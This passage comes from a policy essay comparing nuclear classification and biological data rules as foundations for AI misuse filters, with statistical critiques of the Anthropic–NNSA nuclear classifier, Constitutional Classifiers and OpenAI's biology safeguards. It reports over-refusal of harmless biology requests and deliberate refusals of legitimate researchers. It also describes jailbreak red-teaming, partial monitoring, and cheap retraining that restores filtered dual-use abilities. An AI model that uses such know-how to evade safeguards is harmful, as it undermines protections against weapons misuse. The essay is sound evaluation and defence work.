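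This answer works only if the panel and the approval process are fast. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves complain that NIH committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data. Pannu notes that the Chinese researcher who released the genome did not ask the government for permission. The vaccine designers relied on studies of the original SARS virus, whose outbreak had ended long before. If the levels had applied when scientists did those studies, the exemption would have lapsed when that outbreak ended.

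One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when health authorities report an outbreak of a new virus, and require the panel to act to restore them. Researchers would then not have to wait for the panel to meet. However, some dangerous data might become public during a small outbreak that soon ended, and nobody could recall it afterward.

### The two fields compared

The table compares Restricted Data with the US policy on biological research and the proposed data levels.

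| | Nuclear: Restricted Data | Biology: 2026 US policy | Biology: proposed data levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress wrote the definition; the Department of Energy applies it | Researchers first, then their institution, the funding agency and, for potentially dangerous work, a national review body | Researchers first, then a committee, under rules from an independent board |
| What the rule sorts | Information | Experiments | New datasets, mainly about viruses |
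| When a label attaches | As soon as the information exists, under the "born secret" doctrine | Before funding, with further checks during the research | Before data collection begins |
| Whether the criteria are public | The general criteria are; many detailed guides are not | Yes | Yes |
| Legitimate work near the line | Reactor engineering, uranium enrichment and fusion research, much of it already declassified | A great deal, including research on vaccines, drug resistance and disease surveillance | Much of virology, but perhaps only 1% of biological data |

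The fifth premise is right about authority. The Department of Energy can decide whether a particular fact is secret, while the biological bodies rule only on a proposed experiment or, if governments adopt the data levels, on a dataset. Biology also has more legitimate work that borders on dangerous knowledge, because researchers who want to prevent a disease must often study what makes it dangerous.

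Anyone can argue about biology's criteria, an advantage the premise leaves out. NSABB published the minority's reasons alongside the majority's. Epstein could compare the number of reviewed projects with a survey and show that something had gone wrong. Within six weeks of the *Science* paper, the Virginia blog post identified a specific weakness in the outbreak exemption. Outsiders could not examine the Department of Energy's 1997 declassification proposals in the same way, because the list was secret.

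Openness has drawbacks. A very precise public rule could show a malicious reader which data to look for, and the H5N1 board still heard some of its evidence in private. More than 20 years of debate since the Fink report have not produced a definition that experts apply consistently. But a developer can at least publish the rule it adopts so that others can find its mistakes.

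## The nuclear filter built by Anthropic and the US government

The argument's third premise is that developers can turn the legal definition of nuclear secrets into something a filter can use. A company's staff cannot read the classification guides, but Anthropic and the NNSA worked around this restriction in 2024 and 2025 to build a filter. Their filter is the main real-world test of the premise.

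### From secret tests to a shareable list

In April 2024 NNSA specialists began to "red team" Claude, attacking it as a malicious user might to see what it would reveal. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They worked in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. People with clearances could presumably compare Claude's answers there with what they knew to be secret, without telling the company anything. Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found.

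After about a year of tests, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a safeguard. The NNSA drew on its testers' experience to write the list of risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic describes the list as a way to separate conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Its policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into an AI classifier.

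Anthropic and the NNSA still had to check whether the AI classifier's results matched the NNSA's judgments. They used artificial prompts instead of real conversations because Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to keep some information secret. The NNSA supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. An Anthropic spokesperson put the number at more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the AI classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then used the agency's comments to refine the AI classifier and repeated the process.

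When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, it was already running on part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. The NNSA's indicators can help a filter detect worrying subjects and requests. No filter can reliably tell a scientist from a spy, because both can ask the same question in the same words, although Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* introduced this one as a tool that can distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

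### What classification contributed and what it prevented

The secrecy system helped mainly through its people, because the government already employed specialists who could spend a year testing Claude, and the system gave their judgment authority. Once the NNSA had agreed to a label, Anthropic had little reason to seek a second opinion. A company that asked several virologists for a similar list might get incompatible lists, as the split vote over the H5N1 papers suggests.

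The wording of the Atomic Energy Act contributed much less, because the filter targets concerning conversations rather than everything the Act covers. Outsiders can't tell how closely the indicators follow the classification guides.

The third premise is therefore correct that the government's knowledge can be put into a form a filter can use, but wrong that a developer can do this alone, since the NNSA had to decide what it could safely tell Anthropic.

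Secrecy prevented the NNSA from explaining its judgments. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the agency shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" from its evaluations. An engineer who has the indicator but does not know why the subject is dangerous can match conversations against it, but cannot work out which related subjects deserve the same treatment and so must ask the NNSA about anything the indicator does not clearly cover.

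The NNSA may also have left some of the most sensitive subjects off the list to keep it shareable, since naming a subject as a warning sign reveals that it matters. If so, Anthropic would not know which ones, and the filter could miss conversations that the agency's own staff would recognize at once.

Using prompts eased the difficulty created by the official rule against commenting on public texts. A prompt is mostly a request, and an expert reveals less by labeling a request as worrying than by confirming a technical claim. This may be why the NNSA could check hundreds of labels. The agency would probably find it harder to help with a filter that judged whether Claude's answers were technically correct.

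### What the test results show

In the test, the AI classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of prompts in each group, but the percentages are enough to estimate it. Since there were no false positives, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the AI classifier missed. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

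h × 0.052 = 0.038,

so h = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. With 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign, and the AI classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

The absence of false positives sounds like the most impressive result, but it rests on those 81 or so prompts. When a test of n independent cases produces no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that gives

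3 / 81 ≈ 3.7%.

The result is therefore compatible with a filter that wrongly flags one in 27 harmless conversations of the kind tested. The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the filter "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning." The detection rate has better support, since 219 harmful prompts would put the true rate between roughly 91% and 97%.

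Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The calculation treats the prompts as independent, but Anthropic generated them from a smaller set of NNSA examples, and 81 variations on a few themes provide less information than 81 unrelated questions would. Anthropic also adjusted the AI classifier between rounds of testing. If engineers had already used the final test prompts to improve the classifier, the final figures overstate the filter's performance. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and Anthropic does not say whether it saved unused prompts for the final round.

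The accuracy figure, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in its announcement, is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test, and one that flagged nothing would score close to 100% on ordinary traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless.

### From the test to real conversations

Claude's real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful conversations than the test did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the filter examines 10 million conversations, of which 100 are concerning. It catches 94.8% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, a much lower rate than the test could establish. It would then produce about 95 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct would be

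95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. By the same rule of thumb, a developer would have to test more than 300,000 harmless conversations without a false flag to demonstrate that rate, while the NNSA checked labels for a few hundred prompts.

This example is too pessimistic because most of the 10 million conversations would have nothing to do with nuclear technology, and the filter should hardly ever flag them. If 10,000 of the conversations concerned nuclear subjects and the filter made mistakes only among those, even a false positive rate of 3.7% would produce about 370 false flags alongside the 95 correct ones. About one flag in five would then be correct. The burden on reviewers depends heavily on how many people ask innocent questions about nuclear subjects, and that number can change quickly.

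When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, Anthropic saw the filter flag some conversations that were only about the news. Such a surge is hard to anticipate when writing benign test prompts. These mistakes also tend to cluster, because many people ask about the same event within a few days, so an average error rate may understate how many false alarms reviewers face in a bad week.

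Anthropic resolved these cases with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which examines many flagged conversations together. With that context, the system correctly identified these cases as harmless discussions of current events. In the 10 million example, if the second step dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false flags and kept all 95 correct ones, about half of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic has not said how many false flags the step removed in practice, or whether it also dismissed any conversations that deserved attention. Wrongly dismissing a conversation is a real possibility during a crisis, when one serious request for help with a weapon could be among thousands of questions about the news.

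Anthropic had time to review conversations in groups because it was using the filter to monitor traffic. A false flag takes reviewers some effort and reduces the user's privacy somewhat, but it need not stop Claude from answering. If Anthropic had used the same filter to block answers, it would have had to act before it could compare one conversation with others, and Claude might have refused to discuss a war with people who had just read about it.

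There is less evidence about how well the filter detects misuse. In Anthropic's best example, the filter flagged deliberately concerning prompts that the company's own red teamers were using in routine tests, unaware that the filter was running. This was fairer than the synthetic test in one way, because the red teamers had not written their prompts with this filter in mind. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they tried, and someone who wanted a weapon would have more reason to disguise a request.

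The concerning conversations that the filter misses in real use are hard to count, because someone who knows what to look for would have to search the conversations it did not flag. The NNSA knows what to look for but doesn't have the conversations, and Anthropic, which has them, knows only part of what to look for. Synthetic prompts can't replace that search. Anthropic's statement that the filter "performed well" after deployment is therefore mainly evidence about the conversations it flagged.

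The filter also misses everything outside the share of traffic that it monitors, and Anthropic did not publish that share. If it is s, and the filter detects a fraction d of the concerning conversations it examines, the chance of catching someone who has k such conversations is

1 − (1 − s × d)^k,

provided that Anthropic chooses conversations at random and the filter's mistakes are independent. With a share of 10% and a detection rate of 94.8%, the chance is about 9% for a single conversation and 86% for 20. Partial monitoring is thus much better at finding persistent users than at stopping one dangerous answer. The chances would be lower if the same disguise fooled the filter every time.

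### Testing without clearances

Companies outside such a partnership have a more basic problem, since they can't fully measure whether their models are dangerous. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged this in its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, a model it has since replaced. It had tested the model with two sets of multiple-choice questions, both written by a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mainly on topics relevant to the spread of weapons, and the other had 87 that required expert or practical knowledge.

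OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data to evaluate GPT-4.5, and it warned that this limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process." It thought a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy. Based on public evidence and what it was able to test, OpenAI believed that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. It also noted that the physical steps are hard.

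OpenAI's deep research system scored highest on both sets, with 77% on the first and 74% on the second. An outsider can't tell from these scores whether such a system is close to helping with the steps that OpenAI could not test. A model might score well because it has learned a lot of public nuclear engineering, or score badly and still help with something the questions left out.

The same gap could affect the filtering of training data. OpenAI said it had removed "a highly targeted set" of material on the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that this material had little or no legitimate use. If OpenAI chose the nuclear part without help from people with clearances, it could have recognized obviously dangerous texts but might have missed an obscure paper that a weapon designer would consider important.

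A partnership with the NNSA solves only part of this problem. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear tests of its own and relied on the NNSA. Anthropic did not publish the results, and the agency gave it only broad measures and guidance. The same document describes ten kinds of biological evaluation, often with the passing score and the model's result, so a virologist can argue that a test is too easy. A nuclear physicist who doubts the NNSA's conclusions has no published test to criticize, and even Anthropic may not know which questions caused concern.

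Nuclear weapons have also become less prominent in Anthropic's published safety rules. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still used a danger threshold that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. By July 2026, the weapons thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, named only chemical and biological weapons. The policy does mention weapons development in general as a field where automated research could become dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new version of the policy, covers four priority risks. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, and the others are sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

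Anthropic may consider the nuclear risk less urgent, or may see little use in a threshold it can't measure itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not define a nuclear threshold either, so an official definition of what is secret evidently does not give a company a way to measure what its model can do.

### Reliance on a single agency

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about the nuclear filter. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

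The order applied to the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology," according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The dispute over military contracts had therefore also put work on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons under review. The department and the company had many other ties. The previous July, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory would make Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000. In an announcement about the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy science program, Anthropic had listed the nuclear filter among its past projects with the department and said it hoped to expand the relationship.

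The order did not necessarily affect the filter, because Anthropic already had the list of indicators and can run an AI classifier on its own customers' conversations without any agency using Claude. The order is more likely to affect the NNSA's tests, because its staff have to use Claude to carry them out. If the tests stopped, nobody with access to the secrets would check new models or revise the indicators as those models became more capable. The filter would keep running but gradually become out of date. Anthropic might not notice, since it depends on the NNSA to tell it what the filter should catch.

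The spokesperson's comment in March appears to be the latest public statement on what happened to the nuclear work. Other parts of the government continued to deal with Anthropic. In June an official confirmed that the company's Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified government systems during testing (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). That month the administration also directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary program in which the government can examine advanced AI systems for up to a month before release. By late June Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026).

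These events show that the break was incomplete, but not whether the NNSA was still testing Claude for nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists chemical and biological evaluations in its table of contents but no nuclear section. The missing section is weak evidence about whether the tests had ended, because Anthropic had already reorganized its risk reporting around the four priorities in version 3.0 of its policy, dated February 24, three days before Trump's order. The government could also examine nuclear risks under the voluntary program, but the program's existence doesn't show that the government has done so for any particular model.

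In August 2025, Anthropic planned to share its approach to the filter with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that they could easily implement the tool. There is no clear public record that another company has done so. The software may well be easy to copy, but another developer would have different models and a different mix of users, and it would need someone to check the filter's labels again. Anthropic described the approach as one that developers could follow "in partnership with NNSA."

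That means the NNSA's time and willingness to help limit the whole industry. A small company may struggle to get the agency's attention, and the agency would have good reason not to give its indicators to a developer in a rival country. A biology company that fell out with a government agency could hire virologists from universities and continue most of its work. In the nuclear field, experts outside the government can help with public material, but anyone who uses Restricted Data needs official permission. The government could make the arrangement more dependable by keeping safety tests separate from its purchasing decisions, so that a dispute over a military contract would not interrupt the tests.

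## How filters have performed in biology

No agency can resolve a developer's doubts about biological information as the NNSA can about nuclear information, and no law defines which biological information is sensitive. Developers have instead based biological filters on papers that experts had already sorted, rules that a company wrote for itself, and organism names in protein databases. The performance of these filters shows how much the lack of a legal definition matters in practice.

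### Removing documents before training

In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an unusually detailed test of training-data filtering. They trained several language models from scratch, varying the documents used to train each one. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Most of the text came from about 410 million web documents, and a short final phase added more scientific papers.

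To build a filter, the team took examples of dangerous text from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. Its creators had gathered 24,453 papers on sensitive topics in biology and a larger set on biology in general. They chose material related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so WMDP measures a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from the sensitive papers, and the team flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. In the milder version, an AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, and the team removed 4.96% of that phase's documents.

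Both versions of the filter worked. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43%, the strictly filtered one 35% and the mildly filtered one 34%. These scores exclude 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24% and 27%, about the same as guessing. The average score on four general tests was 56% without the filter, just under 56% with the strict version and 58% with the mild one. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

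The list of terms was crude when used alone. In one test it caught 98.2% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. About 36% of the test documents were sensitive. If q is the share of flags that are correct, the false positive rate follows from the detection rate d and the base rate b:

f = d × b / (1 − b) × (1 − q) / q = 0.982 × 0.554 × 1.272 ≈ 0.69.

The list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the test, many of which were ordinary biology papers. But it flagged only 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of documents the filter was applied to.

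O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a real developer would have to draw a careful boundary around dual-use knowledge, but they used WMDP as their target instead of drawing one themselves. Their experiment shows that a developer can remove a body of knowledge once someone has defined it, but not that WMDP's creators defined the right one.

Later that month Anthropic reported a similar experiment that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used an AI classifier to score every document and removed those that scored above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics,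 code or prose. WMDP has no nuclear questions, so the experiment didn't test how well the nuclear part of the filter worked.

Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of detecting harmful text. On artificial test documents, a large model that followed written rules did best, slightly ahead of a small model trained on labeled examples. But when the team added the rule-following model as a second check on real training data, the filter no longer reduced hazardous knowledge. They suggest that real documents differ from artificial ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in simple instructions.

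If the second explanation is right, labeled examples are more useful to a developer than a written definition, and biology's open literature can supply plenty of them. The first explanation gives reason to doubt the nuclear filter's published accuracy, which comes entirely from artificial prompts.

Companies reveal much less about how they filter training data for their commercial models. OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of its 2025 open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge," according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that large companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

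### Leaving viruses out of biological models

A text filter has to judge what a document is about. Developers of protein or DNA models can use a simpler rule, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes.

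*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering the training data made the open version of ESM3 substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. Other researchers retrained Evo 2 on the viral genomes that had been excluded from its training data and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much the exclusion had reduced those abilities.

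To make that comparison for protein models, Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of an older model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, excluded 4.8% of the entries in the database. The team then measured how well each model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory results, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, mainly because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses.

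Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best. The filtered models predicted mutations in some other families almost as well as the unfiltered ones. "Viral" is a very clear filtering rule, but it did not reliably remove dangerous abilities, and most of the proteins it covers are harmless. A precise category makes a filter easy to apply and check, but it can still be a poor match for what is dangerous.

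### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text over 10,000 steps. Their filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid the suppression but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

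The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attempt costs about $50 in computing, and they restored the lost performance of their own largest protein model for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but they tested no model above 3 billion parameters.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, because creating the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000. That is reasonable for text, since an attacker would need to know which papers matter, but not for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Restricting new data, as the Biosecurity Data Levels would, might partly solve this problem. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they removed only certain virus families from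 the training data, the models lost ability mainly on those families and did not make up for it by learning from others.

Filtering has another weakness in text models. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. A method that interferes with the model's processing of sensitive topics reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution.

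None of these weaknesses comes from the lack of a legal definition. Even if a government defined dangerous virology perfectly, someone could still download a model and retrain it on that material.

### Anthropic's conversation filters

Anthropic's main conversation filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are based on a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what users may and may not ask. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial conversations and trains AI classifiers on them. In one of its examples, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemicals listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty. Even a company that writes its own rules will therefore borrow a legal list where a suitable one exists.

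In early 2025, Anthropic tested the first version of its filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filter reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

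The second version, from January 2026, adds much less computing, about 1%. A simple detector checks the patterns inside Claude while it writes an answer. This takes almost no extra computing because Claude produces those patterns anyway. If the detector finds something suspicious, a stronger AI classifier examines the question and the answer together. The detector can raise many false alarms because they lead only to this second check.

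Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran this version on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of conversations, or 500 in a million. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of conversations. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the example near the start, at most one flag in five could be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in that example.

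Anthropic also chose how many false alarms to accept. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of each earlier version so that it flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well it withstood attack.

To test its filters' resistance, Anthropic paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The company counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the newest version, compared with 13 in 695,000 against a system of the older design. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions.

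The gain in resistance is much less well established than the savings in cost and the drop in false alarms. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats attempts as independent, although testers learn from one attempt to the next. Experts working outside the reward program also broke an intermediate version using automated tools and considerable effort.

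The figures do not describe biology alone. The constitution covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not report the results separately.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI publishes separate figures for biology, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes several layers of protection. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast AI classifier then checks whether a conversation concerns biology or another sensitive field, and a slower one compares the model's answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another detector monitors the model's internal patterns and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help.

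The list of threats takes the place of a legal definition. To test its safeguards, OpenAI also wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. The company does not publish the scenarios, because they could help an attacker, but it shared them with selected outsiders for criticism. It also brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity experts for two days to discuss the dangers of more capable models. Biology therefore has a few secrets of its own about how someone might misuse a model, but companies can choose whom to tell.

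According to NTI's *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, OpenAI found that a person would need to question a model for weeks or months to make a biological weapon. The company therefore worries less about one bad answer than about a long series of them. If the safeguards stop each dangerous request with probability d, and a person needs k answers, the chance of getting all of them on the first try is

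(1 − d)^k.

SecureBio measured d at 82.9% for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a person who needed five answers would succeed about once in 6,800 tries. The real chance is higher because people can rephrase a question, and a disguise that works once will often work again. Both companies therefore concentrate on finding methods that work across many questions.

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how often models refuse requests that they should refuse, counting an evasive answer as a refusal. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of these requests, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio has noted that answers to the remaining requests can vary a good deal in risk.

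Outside testing also found a fault in OpenAI's next model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes an early variant that, with its separate AI classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. Every variant with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers would have blocked the requests that the faulty one missed. A similar fault in a nuclear filter might never become public, since the NNSA gives even Anthropic only broad results.

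### When biologists are refused

The stricter safeguards have made mistaken refusals more common. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of harmless BioTIER requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from about 34% to 17%. In OpenAI's own test of the model without its other safeguards, refusals of harmless biology questions also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%, as the model became safer on dangerous ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, had refused 8.3% of the harmless questions, so refusals have not risen with every new model.

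These rates were measured on test prompts, so working biologists could fare better or worse. A rate for all traffic can also understate how often the filter flags people in one profession. If biology made up 1% of Claude's conversations and all the flagged conversations were harmless biology questions, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology conversations were flagged. A virologist who asked 20 questions a day might then be flagged daily.

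Some refusals of legitimate researchers are intentional. In addition to the model's own refusals, OpenAI's monitors block help that could make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting certain experiments with respiratory viruses. A scientist developing a treatment may need that help. OpenAI calls its action against accounts "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag some valuable defensive work. A test that counts such requests as harmful will score these refusals as successes, even when the person asking had a good reason.

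### Checking the person instead of the text

OpenAI's response is to give vetted organizations more permissive access. Under its Trusted Access for Biology Research program, the company verifies an institution, reviews its planned work, and continues to monitor its use. Members can get help with some dual-use work that the public cannot, but the most dangerous categories stay blocked for everyone. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), on OpenAI's specialized life sciences model, covers uses such as medicinal chemistry and genomics, and lists trust-based access among the safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has promoted a managed-access framework for biological AI tools that also matches access to the user.

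Much biological text is neither dangerous nor safe in itself, so verifying who is asking can partly replace defining dangerous content. Under the earlier rule, a refusal is worthwhile only if the added chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the benefit lost by refusing. Checking a researcher's employer and project lowers that chance. Refusing also loses more benefit when the question comes from a laboratory developing a treatment than when it comes from a curious member of the public. A company can therefore be right to refuse a stranger's question and right to answer the same question from a vetted laboratory, a distinction that a rule about the text alone could not make.

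The nuclear system has always worked partly this way. A security clearance and a need to know determine who may read Restricted Data, and a legal definition determines which information requires them. Managed access gives biology a weaker check on who may see information, without secrecy and mostly without a legal definition of what to restrict. OpenAI still has to decide which requests only vetted users may make and which nobody may make. But a mistake about which requests to limit to vetted users does less harm, because a researcher who is wrongly blocked can apply for access.

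Managed access has its own false negatives and false positives. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and such a person would probably pass any check of employer and project. Someone could also steal a vetted user's account. False positives may include students and self-employed biologists who have a good reason to ask but are unable to get access, because OpenAI's biology program is for organizations. Its similar program for cybersecurity also accepts individuals.

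A developer also cannot check who uses a model that anyone can download. Anthropic has tested one possible answer, called GRAM, which stores knowledge of each dual-use subject in a separate module of the model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the data, without harming general performance. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could use this kind of technique to make two versions of a model and keep the fuller one for trusted users. The published version would still be vulnerable to retraining, as any filtered model is, because GRAM resisted retraining only about as well as filtering did.

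### What can be compared with the nuclear filter

The published results look easy to line up, but each measures something different.

| Filter | What the test used | Harmful items stopped or detected | Harmless items affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and NNSA nuclear filter, 2025 | About 300 artificial prompts | 94.8% | None of about 81 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, first version, 2025 | Jailbreak attempts; real traffic for false alarms | Successful attempts cut from 86% to 4.4% | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points |
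| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Paid testers; real traffic for false alarms | All but one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, 2026 | BioTIER requests | 82.9% | 4.7% of harmless requests |

The nuclear filter detected 94.8% of artificial harmful prompts, and the first Constitutional Classifiers cut successful jailbreaks by about 95%. These results are not directly comparable because attackers had designed the jailbreak prompts to defeat a model, and a filter that does well on artificial prompts might do badly on those. The Constitutional Classifiers also cover nuclear weapons, so their result can't represent biology in a comparison of the two fields.

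The nuclear test and BioTIER are the most comparable, because both count mistakes on harmless prompts. The nuclear filter's rate was probably below 3.7%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 4.7%. Nuclear filtering might be more precise, but the gap might also come from differences between the tests. The nuclear test measured one AI classifier, while BioTIER measured a whole system, including the model's own evasive answers. Different people also wrote the two sets of prompts, and the harmless examples in one set may be closer to harmful ones than those in the other. The choice of examples can change the results a lot. The *Deep Ignorance* word list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in one collection and no more than 8.42% of all documents in another. Anthropic has not published the nuclear filter's cost or its flag rate on real traffic, so neither can be compared.

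The amount of testing is easier to compare. In biology, outside researchers have trained filtered models from scratch and released them for others to attack. Companies have run filters that block answers in real time, replaced them with versions that cost less to run, and let an independent group publish results on both kinds of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for two levels of dangerous biological capability. The nuclear field has one well-documented filter, which a single agency checked with a few hundred prompts. On this evidence, biological filters are more developed and much more openly tested, even though biology lacks the definition that classification gives the nuclear field.

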